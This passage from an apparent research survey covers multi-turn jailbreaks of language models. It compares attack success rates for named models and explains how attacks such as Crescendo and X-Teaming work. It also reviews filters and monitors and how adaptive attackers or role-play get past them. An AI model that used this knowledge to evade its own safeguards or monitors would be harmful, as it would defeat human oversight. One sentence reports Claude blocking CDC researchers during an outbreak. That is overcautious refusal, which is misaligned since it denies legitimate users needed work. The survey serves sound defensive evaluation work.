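In May 2026, Conley and Chang published a similar pair of tests on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts and carried out 6,986 multi-turn attacks in all, or about 466 per model. Multi-turn ASR ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. These nine models show how varied the results were:

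| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
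| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other six were four Claude models and the Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4, with multi-turn rates between 12.18% and 16.20%. Most of these rates are too close to rank, because at around 12% the uncertainty from chance alone is about 3 percentage points either way, and more if attacks on the same goal tend to end the same way.

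A model that resists single-prompt attacks can still be vulnerable to multi-turn ones, so single-prompt results alone can mislead buyers. Fewer than 3% of single-prompt attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded, compared with about a quarter of multi-turn attacks.

Single-turn attacks succeeded much more often than multi-turn attacks against Amazon's three Nova models. An attacker in a conversation can always open with a single-turn jailbreak, so for the same goals and the same skill, the multi-turn rate should be at least as high as the single-turn rate. The gap must therefore come partly from the tests. Conley and Chang chose their single-turn prompts partly because they had high success rates, and many relied on particular tricks. One type, called "Imposter AI", worked 37.50% of the time across the 15 models. The Nova models may be vulnerable to tricks like these, which the multi-turn attacker did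 not use.

Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of the 15 models, but a third of the single-prompt attacks on it succeeded. A real attacker would use whichever method worked, so it was not necessarily the safest model.

The averages also combine very different goals. Across all 15 models, multi-turn attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time for bomb threats and 61.33% for the category Conley and Chang label "murder". Many deployers would worry less about system prompt extraction (41.33%) and "branded content" (48.00%). Each model faced only about five attacks in most categories, which is too few to compare models on a particular harm, so a deployer with a specific concern needs its own test.

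The largest effect of a single setting was on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. With reasoning switched on, so that the model worked through the request before answering, multi-turn ASR fell from 88.30% to 43.47% and single-turn ASR from 34.15% to 23.98%. Reasoning may help a model notice where a conversation is heading. But this is a single comparison, and xAI may have trained or filtered the two modes differently.

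Reasoning does not guarantee that a model will resist multi-step attacks. In *MT-JailBench*, the strongest attack succeeded on 81% of goals against Grok 4.1 Fast and 89% against Nemotron 3 Nano, both with reasoning on. Based on the Grok result, a deployer who turns reasoning off to save time or money should test the model again in that mode.

### Are open-weight models weaker?

The averages from the two Cisco studies were 64% for the eight open-weight models and 28% for the 15 closed ones. These figures seem to support the common view in the CBS News headline *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Cisco drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that multi-turn vulnerability is a structural property of current leading models, whether or not their weights are public.

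The two averages are not comparable because the closed models were newer and the studies counted successes differently. The second study calculated success per attack, with about 4.8 attacks per conversation, whereas the first, by its own description, judged whole conversations. This could explain part of the difference between 64% and 28%, since one success in a conversation with five attacks is a 20% success rate per attack and 100% per conversation.

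*MT-JailBench* allows a better comparison because it tested 12 open-weight and nine closed models with the same goals, attacks, budget and judge. Each figure in this table is the share of 159 goals on which the attack succeeded. "Combined" is an attack that uses Crescendo's way of writing messages and X-Teaming's revision and control.

| Model | Weights | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
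| Ministral 3 8B | Open | 87% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 65% | 60% | 90% |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 69% | 74% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 30B | Open | 74% | 62% | 89% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Open | 65% | 58% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 73% | 53% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 79% | 82% | 84% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Open | 63% | 68% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 65% | 73% | 82% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Closed | 50% | 62% | 81% |
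| Gemma 4 E4B | Open | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 64% | 56% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Open | 58% | 48% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | Open | 58% | 48% | 71% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Closed | 28% | 23% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 63% | 40% | 64% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Open | 42% | 38% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Closed | 36% | 40% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 25% | 33% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 31% | 3% | 25% |
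| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 21% | 1% | 18% |

The open-weight models did worse on average. The combined attack succeeded on 81% of goals against them and 57% against the closed models, and the gaps for Crescendo and X-Teaming alone were 18 and 23 percentage points. But the groups overlap a good deal. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast all did worse than five of the 12 open-weight models. Four other closed models did better than every open-weight one.

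Part of the gap reflects which developers publish their weights. The combined attack succeeded least often against Anthropic's two models, both of which are closed. Without them, the average for closed models rises from 57% to 67%, and the gap shrinks from 24 points to 14. Google's larger open Gemma 4 model falls between its closed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.5 models did much better than its open Qwen 3 models, but they are a generation newer and ran with reasoning on, so it's hard to attribute the difference to closed weights.

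The ranking of models also changes with the attack. In Cisco's test, attacks succeeded more often against Gemini 3 Pro (73%) than against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on (43%). The combined attack reversed this order, succeeding 64% of the time against Gemini and 81% against Grok. X-Teaming succeeded against Claude Haiku on only one of the 159 goals, but Crescendo succeeded on 34. A ranking based on one attack is therefore a poor basis for choosing which model to buy.

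Hosting also makes the comparison harder, because testing a downloaded model measures only its weights, while testing a closed model through its developer's service also measures whatever the developer runs around them. *MT-JailBench* warns about this, citing the safety classifiers on GPT-5 and the prompt filtering on Gemini 3 Pro. Conley and Chang describe their results as base-model behaviour, without the content filters of a finished product. But they reached the models through APIs, and from outside it is often impossible to tell whether the model declined or a filter on the developer's server blocked the request.

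Whether this is a flaw depends on the question being asked. If the publisher of the detective novel is choosing between renting a closed model and running a downloaded one, it should compare the hosted system with the bare weights plus the guardrails it would add. The published rates cover the hosted system but not the weights with those guardrails. The rates also can't tell a researcher whether open-weight developers train their models less carefully, because guardrails may hide weaknesses in the closed models' training. The researcher would need tests of closed models with every outside safeguard switched off, which only their developers can run.

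On current evidence, a downloaded model run without added safeguards is probably easier to manipulate in conversation than a typical hosted one. The tests don't show that publishing the weights is the cause, and some hosted models do very badly. The tests also cover only attacks made by sending messages, not those that require the weights.

### Results for current models

The models in these studies are already dated, but newer tests suggest that models still vary widely in how often they comply with dangerous requests, even among open-weight models. In Arena's December 2026 ranking, Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, complied in 8.4%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. When each request was tried five times, M3.1 Flash complied at least once with 68.3% of them.

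Arena did not test conversations, since no one followed up on the models' replies. Models that began by using a tool went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began with text, 凤凰网科技 reports. In 29.5% of cases, the model eventually refused but had already taken one action, which a judge that read only the final message would miss.

Arena left out closed models, so its ranking can't show how they compare with open-weight ones. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models fared worst in a separate set of tests on agents. In the recent experiment on conversations by Wei, Lee and Erichson, described earlier, X-Teaming also succeeded more often against the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash than against the closed GPT-5.6 Luna. This comparison includes only one model of each kind, so it is weak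 evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable in general.

Closed models vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four of them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. Cost is a helpful measure because it takes retries into account, and a low success rate offers little protection if each try is nearly free.

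Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports much lower rates than Cisco does. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks on 54 models and published the chance of success within one attempt. For the three newest closed models with results on both subjects, the rates were:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
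| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These models are newer than the ones Cisco tested, and developers put stronger safeguards on chemical and biological weapons than on most subjects. The low rates therefore don't show that conversations in general have become safer.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. In the latest, in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. About a quarter of the contestants broke at least one model. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are per message, so they are far lower than rates per conversation would be.

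Cisco tested models on biological weapons again in July 2026. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got information on the subject from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. The headline also says that success rates "hit 88%", but this is probably not a rate for biological questions, because it matches the 88.30% for Grok in Cisco's May study, which covered many subjects. The five-turn result shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works or whether the answers would help anyone build a weapon. Gray Swan's rates are more useful for comparing models on this subject.

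Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Such behaviour would improve a model's score on a test that counts only refusals.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, is designed to avoid this. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index gives models harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight. A model that refused everything would therefore lose points. The index uses four public evaluations and a new one that tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when common attack techniques are used.

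Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This is meant to imitate what a motivated attacker could do with each kind of model. Scores on its index therefore reflect how a model is accessed as well as its weights, and a low score for an open-weight model doesn't predict how a product that uses the model with good guardrails would perform.

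The first version also deliberately concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks later. For now, a deployer worried about long conversations can use a good score to shortlist a model, but should then run its own multi-turn test on the finished product.

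## Safeguards that take the whole conversation into account

Developers and deployers can both make multi-turn attacks harder, but nearly every measure has a drawback, usually that the model or product refuses some harmless requests.

### Safety training on conversations

Refusal training mostly uses blunt single requests, so an obvious remedy is to train on conversations as well. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces XGuard-Train, a dataset for this purpose. The researchers used their own attack, also called X-Teaming, to generate 30,000 conversations from 10,000 harmful goals. Where the attack had worked, they replaced the harmful replies with refusals.

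They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 14,000 of these conversations mixed with ordinary instruction data. For comparison, they trained one version on the ordinary data alone and another on the ordinary data plus SafeMTData, a set of 1,680 conversations from the developers of ActorAttack.

| Training data | X-Teaming | X-Teaming, larger budget | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 80.5% | not reported | 44.0% |
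| With SafeMTData | 49.1% | 93.7% | 8.9% |
| With XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 52.2% | 18.9% |

Training on XGuard-Train cut X-Teaming's attack success rate from 80.5% to 22.6%, but an attacker with more plans and more turns still succeeded about half the time. Each dataset also protected best against the attack that produced it. On Qwen2.5 7B, XGuard-Train roughly halved X-Teaming's success rate but lowered ActorAttack's only from 21.4% to 18.2%.

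Training can protect a model against one attack without protecting it against another. When Rahman and colleagues trained the older Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData, ActorAttack's ASR fell from 79.0% to 21.4%, but X-Teaming's rose from 85.5% to 91.8%. They had tuned X-Teaming's settings on the hardened model, which makes this a harsher test than most, but anyone who downloads a model can do the same.

It's hard to tell how many harmless requests XGuard-Train causes a model to refuse. Rahman and colleagues ran XSTest, a common test for wrongful refusals, but the converted score they report among the attack success rates doesn't isolate those refusals.

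Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this side effect in *X-Boundary*. They trained Llama 3 8B against multi-turn attacks in five ways, all using harmful conversations from SafeMTData. The last column is the average refusal rate on four sets of harmless prompts. These prompts were chosen because they sound harmful, so refusal rates in ordinary use would be much lower.

| Training method | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Harmless prompts refused |
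|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 34.0% | 9.4% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 19.5% | 8.0% | 37.2% |
| Preference training (refusals over harmful replies) | 17.5% | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Gradient ascent (making harmful replies less likely) | 38.5% | 12.0% | 18.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 10.0% | 34.8% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 10.0% | 14.8% |

As noted earlier, circuit breakers trained on single exchanges let more than half of Crescendo attempts through. In another study, with multi-turn examples in the training, Crescendo's ASR fell from 34% to 10%. The two studies used different attack budgets, but the drop is decent evidence that training on single exchanges was part of the problem. The model trained with multi-turn examples also refused about a third of the borderline prompts.

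Lu, Liu and colleagues trace these refusals to exchanges they call "boundary-safe", such as a question about what a drug does to the body. The model represents them much as it represents harmful exchanges, so training that disrupts the harmful ones damages them too. X-Boundary tries to separate the two by minimising a weighted sum:

L = cₑLₑ + cᵣLᵣ + cₛLₛ

Lₑ and Lᵣ correspond to the two parts of circuit-breaker training. Lₑ disrupts the model's representations of harmful text, and Lᵣ preserves those of harmless text and refusals. Lₛ, the new term, is the average of ReLU(cos(r, b)), where r is the representation of a refusal and b is that of a boundary-safe exchange. The other two terms leave most harmful exchanges with representations similar to those of refusals, so pushing refusals away from boundary-safe exchanges also separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

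The separation is incomplete, since X-Boundary still raised the refusal rate on PHTest, one of the four sets, from 13.7% to 28.7%. All four sets consist of single prompts, so they don't measure how often the model would refuse a harmless customer eight turns into a conversation.

Lu, Liu and colleagues also did not test X-Boundary against X-Teaming, which appeared two months later. Given how X-Teaming performed against a model trained on the same conversations, the 16.5% is probably optimistic. *ShallowDefend*, a more recent training method (October 2026), has a similar gap. It was tested only against scripted attacks replayed word for word, and the paper lists attackers who adapt as an open limitation.

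### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering the training data limits what any conversation can extract. It mainly targets pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, because models acquire most of their core knowledge then, as Casper and colleagues point out.

The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which removed text related to biological hazards from the pretraining data. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this made the model over ten times more resistant to learning the missing capabilities through fine-tuning than methods applied after pretraining did. Tse and colleagues report that this kind of filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

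Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical text, then interrupted ordinary pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. Fine-tuning a model of 1 billion weights to the level of an unfiltered one then took an attacker over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

These models are small by current standards, but filtering may work better in larger ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, the largest of which had 1.8 billion weights.

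None of these results shows a drop in multi-turn ASR, but ASR may be the wrong measure here. A filtered model can still agree to help, so the benefit appears only if the judge checks whether the answer is useful. Filtering doesn't teach a model to refuse, so it shouldn't add wrongful refusals, but it does give people with a legitimate interest in the subject a less knowledgeable model.

Filtering training data also prevents only some harms. Bengio and colleagues find that it seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It would do little to stop a model from writing a threatening letter, which takes no special knowledge. Processing trillions of tokens is expensive, filters make mistakes, and researchers don't yet know which texts produce which abilities. A deployer can also accidentally undo the benefit by letting the model search the web, which may supply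 the missing information.

### A filter that follows the dialogue

In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) describe a guardrail that leaves the model itself unchanged. A small separate network checks each user message before the model receives it.

The filter keeps a running summary of the conversation, called a state. After message k, the new state is

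xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ),

where uₖ is a list of numbers representing the message and f is a trained network. A second network, h, takes the previous state and the new message and estimates the probability that the reply will be unsafe, minus the probability of the likeliest safe outcome. The filter blocks the message if

h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) + η ≥ 0.

Raising η makes the filter stricter. Hu, Robey and Liu trained both networks on multi-turn attacks against GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GPT-4o scoring each reply for harm. These are their results for Llama 3 8B:

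| | No filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack success | 42.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Crescendo success | 45.0% | 36.0% | 18.0% |
| Refusals on XSTest | 7.8% | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam | 66.0% | 64.5% | 46.7% |

The strict setting raises wrongful refusals on XSTest by less than two points but lowers the exam score by 19 points, a drop that a deployer relying on a standard refusal test would have missed. Hu, Robey and Liu attribute the drop to the filter blocking general-knowledge questions that arrive without context. If the filter blocked these questions regardless of difficulty, it must have blocked about 29% of them.

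One of their example conversations shows why such a small change in η matters. Over six turns, a user moves from discussing the appeal of heist films towards planning a robbery. The first message scores −0.56, the third −0.0010 and the sixth 0.0002, so the mild setting blocks only the last. A rewritten sixth message scores −0.0009 and gets through. If scores often bunch just below zero like this, the strict setting will catch many more messages, including harmless ones.

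The filter is much less effective against Crescendo than against ActorAttack. One possible reason is that the state depends only on the user's messages. The networks learned from replies during training, but in use they don't take the model's replies as input, and sensitive content often first appears in those replies in a Crescendo conversation.

Other methods do act on the model's internal state. *BarrierSteer* (2026) describes one whose strength a deployer can change while the model is running, trading usefulness for safety. Its tests used HarmBench prompts rather than long conversations.

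### Filters that read the whole exchange

Chang and colleagues recommend "context-aware guardrails" for deployers of open-weight models. The simplest kind gives an existing filter the earlier messages as well as the latest one. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested the same detector both ways on a set of multi-turn conversations. Giving it the user's accumulated messages, rather than each message alone, reduced the share of harmful conversations it missed from 6.3% to 4.2% and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flagged from 51.2% to 22.0%. A filter that stops more than a fifth of harmless conversations is still unusable in most products.

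Anthropic has reported much smaller drawbacks for its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) checks inputs and outputs, and on 5,000 real conversations with Claude it raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), replaces the input filter with an "exchange classifier". This evaluates the reply as the model writes it, using the conversation so far as context. It is meant to catch replies that look harmless alone, such as the timeline that gives away the detective novel's ending.

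*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the filter's task more precisely. Before each reply is delivered, the filter checks whether that reply, combined with everything already delivered, would give the user enough to carry out something harmful. The aim is to find the earliest turn at which it would. In the bookseller's conversation, the filter could let through the list of visitors and the nephew's train time, but it would need to stop the reply that completed the case against the doctor, whether or not the bookseller ever asked for a timeline.

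Reading a long conversation in full at every turn is slow. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler, 2026) describes a detector that instead compresses each turn separately and uses a small network to compare the turns. On 14,038 conversations, it had an F1 score of 0.94 and half as many false positives as Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative tested, which scored 0.87. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real. The second share falls when attacks are rarer, so the score would be lower in a product where nearly all conversations are harmless.

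### False alarms over ten turns

A filter that is rarely wrong about a message can be wrong about a lot of conversations. Suppose the publisher installs one that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, and that its errors are independent. The share of harmless ten-turn conversations with at least one flag is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9%.

About 5% of harmless conversations would therefore set off the filter, or 14% if they had thirty turns. Real filters can have higher error rates. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. At that rate, it would flag 17% of harmless ten-turn conversations.

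The publisher could wait for a second flag before stopping a conversation. Suppose the filter flags 30% of the messages in an attack, again independently. Out of 10,000 ten-turn conversations, of which 10 are attacks, the two rules would give:

| Rule | Attacks stopped | Harmless conversations stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first flag | 97% (about 10) | 4.9% (488) |
| Stop at the second flag | 85% (8 or 9) | 0.1% (11) |

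If the publisher waits, it misses about one attack in eight but blocks almost no innocent customers. It also stops the other attacks later, possibly after the assistant has revealed the ending.

The independence assumption makes the second rule look better than it is. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless question about poison will probably flag the next one too, so a crime novelist might set off both flags every time. This is a good reason to measure false alarms by conversation. *Conf-Guard* (2026) does so by defining the false refusal rate as the share of harmless conversations that the guardrail halts.

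### Monitors that add up evidence

Counting flags throws away information, since a message that narrowly escapes a flag counts the same as a greeting. A sequential monitor keeps a running total instead. A common version, called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), gives each turn a harm score sₜ and updates the total Sₜ by

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k).

The allowance k lies between the typical scores of harmless turns and attack turns. A turn that scores above k raises the total Sₜ, and one that scores below k lowers it, though never below zero. The monitor halts the conversation when Sₜ reaches a threshold b.

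With k = 0.3 and b = 0.5, suppose the bookseller's five turns score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The totals are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the monitor halts the conversation on the fifth turn. Another customer makes one alarming joke, and that conversation scores 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The totals are 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the monitor lets it continue. A filter that scored each message separately and applied one cut-off would have to treat the two customers alike, because the highest score in both conversations is 0.6.

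This rule provably has the shortest possible worst-case delay for its rate of false alarms, provided that scores average above k once an attack begins and no higher than k in harmless conversations. That condition fails for the role-play attacks in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), where each message is polite and the harm lies in the scene that the messages build up together. The monitor caught 12.1% of successful attacks and raised false alarms on 15.1% of harmless conversations, which is worse than stopping conversations at random.

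The main problem there is the scores, since adding up uninformative numbers gives an uninformative total. Half of the tests scored turns by keywords and half used a language model, so the combined figures may hide a difference between the two methods. A model that scores conversations is also vulnerable because the attacker writes part of its input.

Scores that account for earlier turns and the model's replies should work better. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that checks how events in a conversation follow one another. Including this timing evidence let the monitor detect more attacks on all three test sets, both by the midpoint of the conversation and by the end. On one of these test sets, two ordinary guard models caught 61% and 68% of the attacks, with false positive rates of 17% and 12%.

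### Early warning from the shape of a conversation

An alarm is most useful if it comes before the harmful reply. *SafeDream* (2026) measures this timing as "lead", the number of turns from the alarm until the model complies. A negative lead means the alarm came after the model complied.

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, tried to get an early warning without judging the content of messages. They represented each message as a point in space, so that a conversation became a path, and measured properties such as how far the path travelled and how often it changed direction. Using 7,525 Crescendo conversations of up to eight turns each, they trained simple classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones.

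The classifiers first scored an AUC of 0.99 (0.5 is guessing), mostly by recognising long conversations. Failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61. Llama Guard scored 0.57 on six turns and 0.49 on the first four.

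The shape of a conversation gives a weak early signal of whether an attack will succeed. About 30% of the attacks that the classifiers flagged went on to succeed, compared with 22% of all the attacks in that comparison. Requiring six turns also excluded nearly nine in ten of the successful attacks, because those had finished sooner. The study included no harmless conversations, so it doesn't show whether shape can distinguish an attacker from an ordinary customer.

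### Goals split across conversations

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* proposes "stateful" defences against attacks that split a goal over several conversations. These defences keep a record of each account's past requests and replies, and block the user once the record contains enough evidence of misuse.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes a harder case, in which the attacker alternates the real sub-requests with harmless, unrelated ones. Averaging over all of an account's requests would halve the signal, so a monitor has to identify which requests belong together.

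Attackers can also use several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups related conversations from different accounts and judges each group as a whole. In tests on simulated cyberattacks, it caught 81 to 87% of attack campaigns and flagged 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% of campaigns and flagged 2.7% of harmless conversations.

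That is a real but modest improvement. The test had ten harmless conversations for every attack, and a typical product would have far more. If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, even a 2.4% false alarm rate means at least 24 false alarms for each attack detected. These rates suit a system that sends cases to a human reviewer better than one that closes accounts automatically. Linking accounts also requires the operator to store and compare what customers write, which reduces their privacy in a way these percentages don't measure.

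### Twelve defences against attackers who adapted

Most of the results so far come from attacks that were not designed to beat the safeguard being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The defences included special system prompts, safety training, filters, and methods that rely on information hidden from the attacker. Most were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

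Their automated attacks repeatedly propose an input, score the result, then keep the best candidates and improve them. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to defeat some of the defences by hand. In 29 scenarios where they could compare the two methods, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

In Cisco's report, Chang and colleagues cite this study as evidence about conversations and attribute its high success rates to "adaptive multi-turn strategies". That is a mistake, because although the attackers made many attempts, each was a single input, revised after the previous result. The study shows the difference between fixed and adapted attacks, but doesn't measure how much a conversation adds to an attack's success.

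Ten of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection. Only two targeted jailbreaks, and one of those, circuit breakers, failed in 100% of cases. None of the multi-turn safeguards described above was among the 12. But several belong to the same families, and most have faced only the kind of testing that made the 12 look strong, so it would be surprising if they all held up.

Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacks some advantages, such as seeing a filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a customer in a chat window normally wouldn't see. Deployers can unknowingly give attackers the same advantage by installing a filter that anyone can download, because an attacker can then practise on a private copy of both the filter and the model. A deployer who uses a published filter should at least keep its thresholds private and add something the attacker can't download, such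 as monitoring across accounts.

Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. They object to treating a low ASR on old attacks as proof of safety. The practical lesson for deployers is to have someone who knows how the guardrails work spend time trying to get past them.

### Safeguards that don't need to recognise an attack

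A deployer can also limit what a successful attack would achieve. Booksellers need only the novel's themes, characters and opening chapters. If the publisher removes the last chapters from the system prompt, the model can't reveal the ending unless it works it out or already knows it. Removing the chapters is the deployer's equivalent of filtering the training data, and it causes no wrongful refusals.

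Limiting the product to a narrow subject helps in a similar way. An assistant that discusses only the publisher's catalogue can decline questions about chemistry without deciding whether they are dangerous. But a narrow scope won't protect a secret within the subject, and an attacker may try to present a forbidden topic as part of a book's plot. Enforcing the limit with a separate topic filter is also safer than relying on a rule in the system prompt. There are few published tests of these measures against multi-turn attacks, so the case for them is based mostly on reasoning.

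Rate limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make, but they would have to be strict to stop a capable one. Across the models and defences that Nasr and colleagues tested with their automated search, the median number of attempts before a first success ranged from 13 to 110, excluding searches that never succeeded. A limit of several hundred messages a day would hardly interfere with that. A limit on refusals would be better targeted, since few ordinary customers receive ten refusals in an afternoon. New accounts should have lower limits, or an attacker will open more accounts to get around the limits.

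### Who can install each safeguard

"Operator" in this table means whoever runs the service, which may be a deployer or a developer that hosts its own model.

| Safeguard | Who can install it | Survives a download? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training on conversations | Developer, or a deployer who fine-tunes | Yes, until someone alters the weights | Good against familiar attacks: X-Boundary cut ActorAttack's ASR from 58.5% to 16.5%. Weaker against new or better-funded ones |
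| Filtering of training data | Developer | Yes, and it is costly to reverse | Over ten times more resistant to relearning than later methods; effect on multi-turn ASR unmeasured |
| Filter that follows the dialogue | Operator | No | Cut ActorAttack's ASR from 42.5% to 12.0% at the mild setting, but Crescendo's only from 45.0% to 36.0% |
| Filter that reads the whole exchange | Operator | No | Fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks than reading single messages; adaptive attackers have beaten similar filters |
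| Sequential monitor | Operator | No | Sound in theory, but depends on the scores; one version caught only 12.1% of role-play attacks |
| Warning from a conversation's shape | Operator | No | Weak: AUC of 0.61 after two turns, with no harmless conversations in the test |
| Linking conversations and accounts | Operator with user accounts | No | Caught 81 to 87% of simulated campaigns, against 75% for a standard monitor |
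| Narrow scope and withheld information | Deployer | No, it belongs to the product | Mostly reasoning; withheld information is the most dependable part |
| Rate limits | Operator | No | Indirect: automated attacks often needed only tens of attempts |

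## Deciding whether to release the weights

A multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) is of limited use in deciding whether to release a model's weights, because someone who has the weights doesn't need a multi-turn conversation to get past refusals. They can use a prompt that works on nearly every request, or change the weights until the model stops refusing.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study from FAR.AI, shows how little effort it can take to jailbreak a large open-weight model. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it refused every direct request. Three simple attacks then succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every subject area. Each took an attacker between 15 minutes and two and a half hours, and the quickest reused a jailbreak posted on social media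 for an earlier DeepSeek model. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

A newer open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, did no better. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% when the same short piece of text was used with every request.

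The DeepSeek tests used the company's official API and did not change the weights, so they are evidence that attackers can bypass refusals, but not that attackers can remove them. OpenAI tested whether refusals could be removed from gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The copy's refusal rate fell to almost 0%, and it performed as well as before on general benchmarks.

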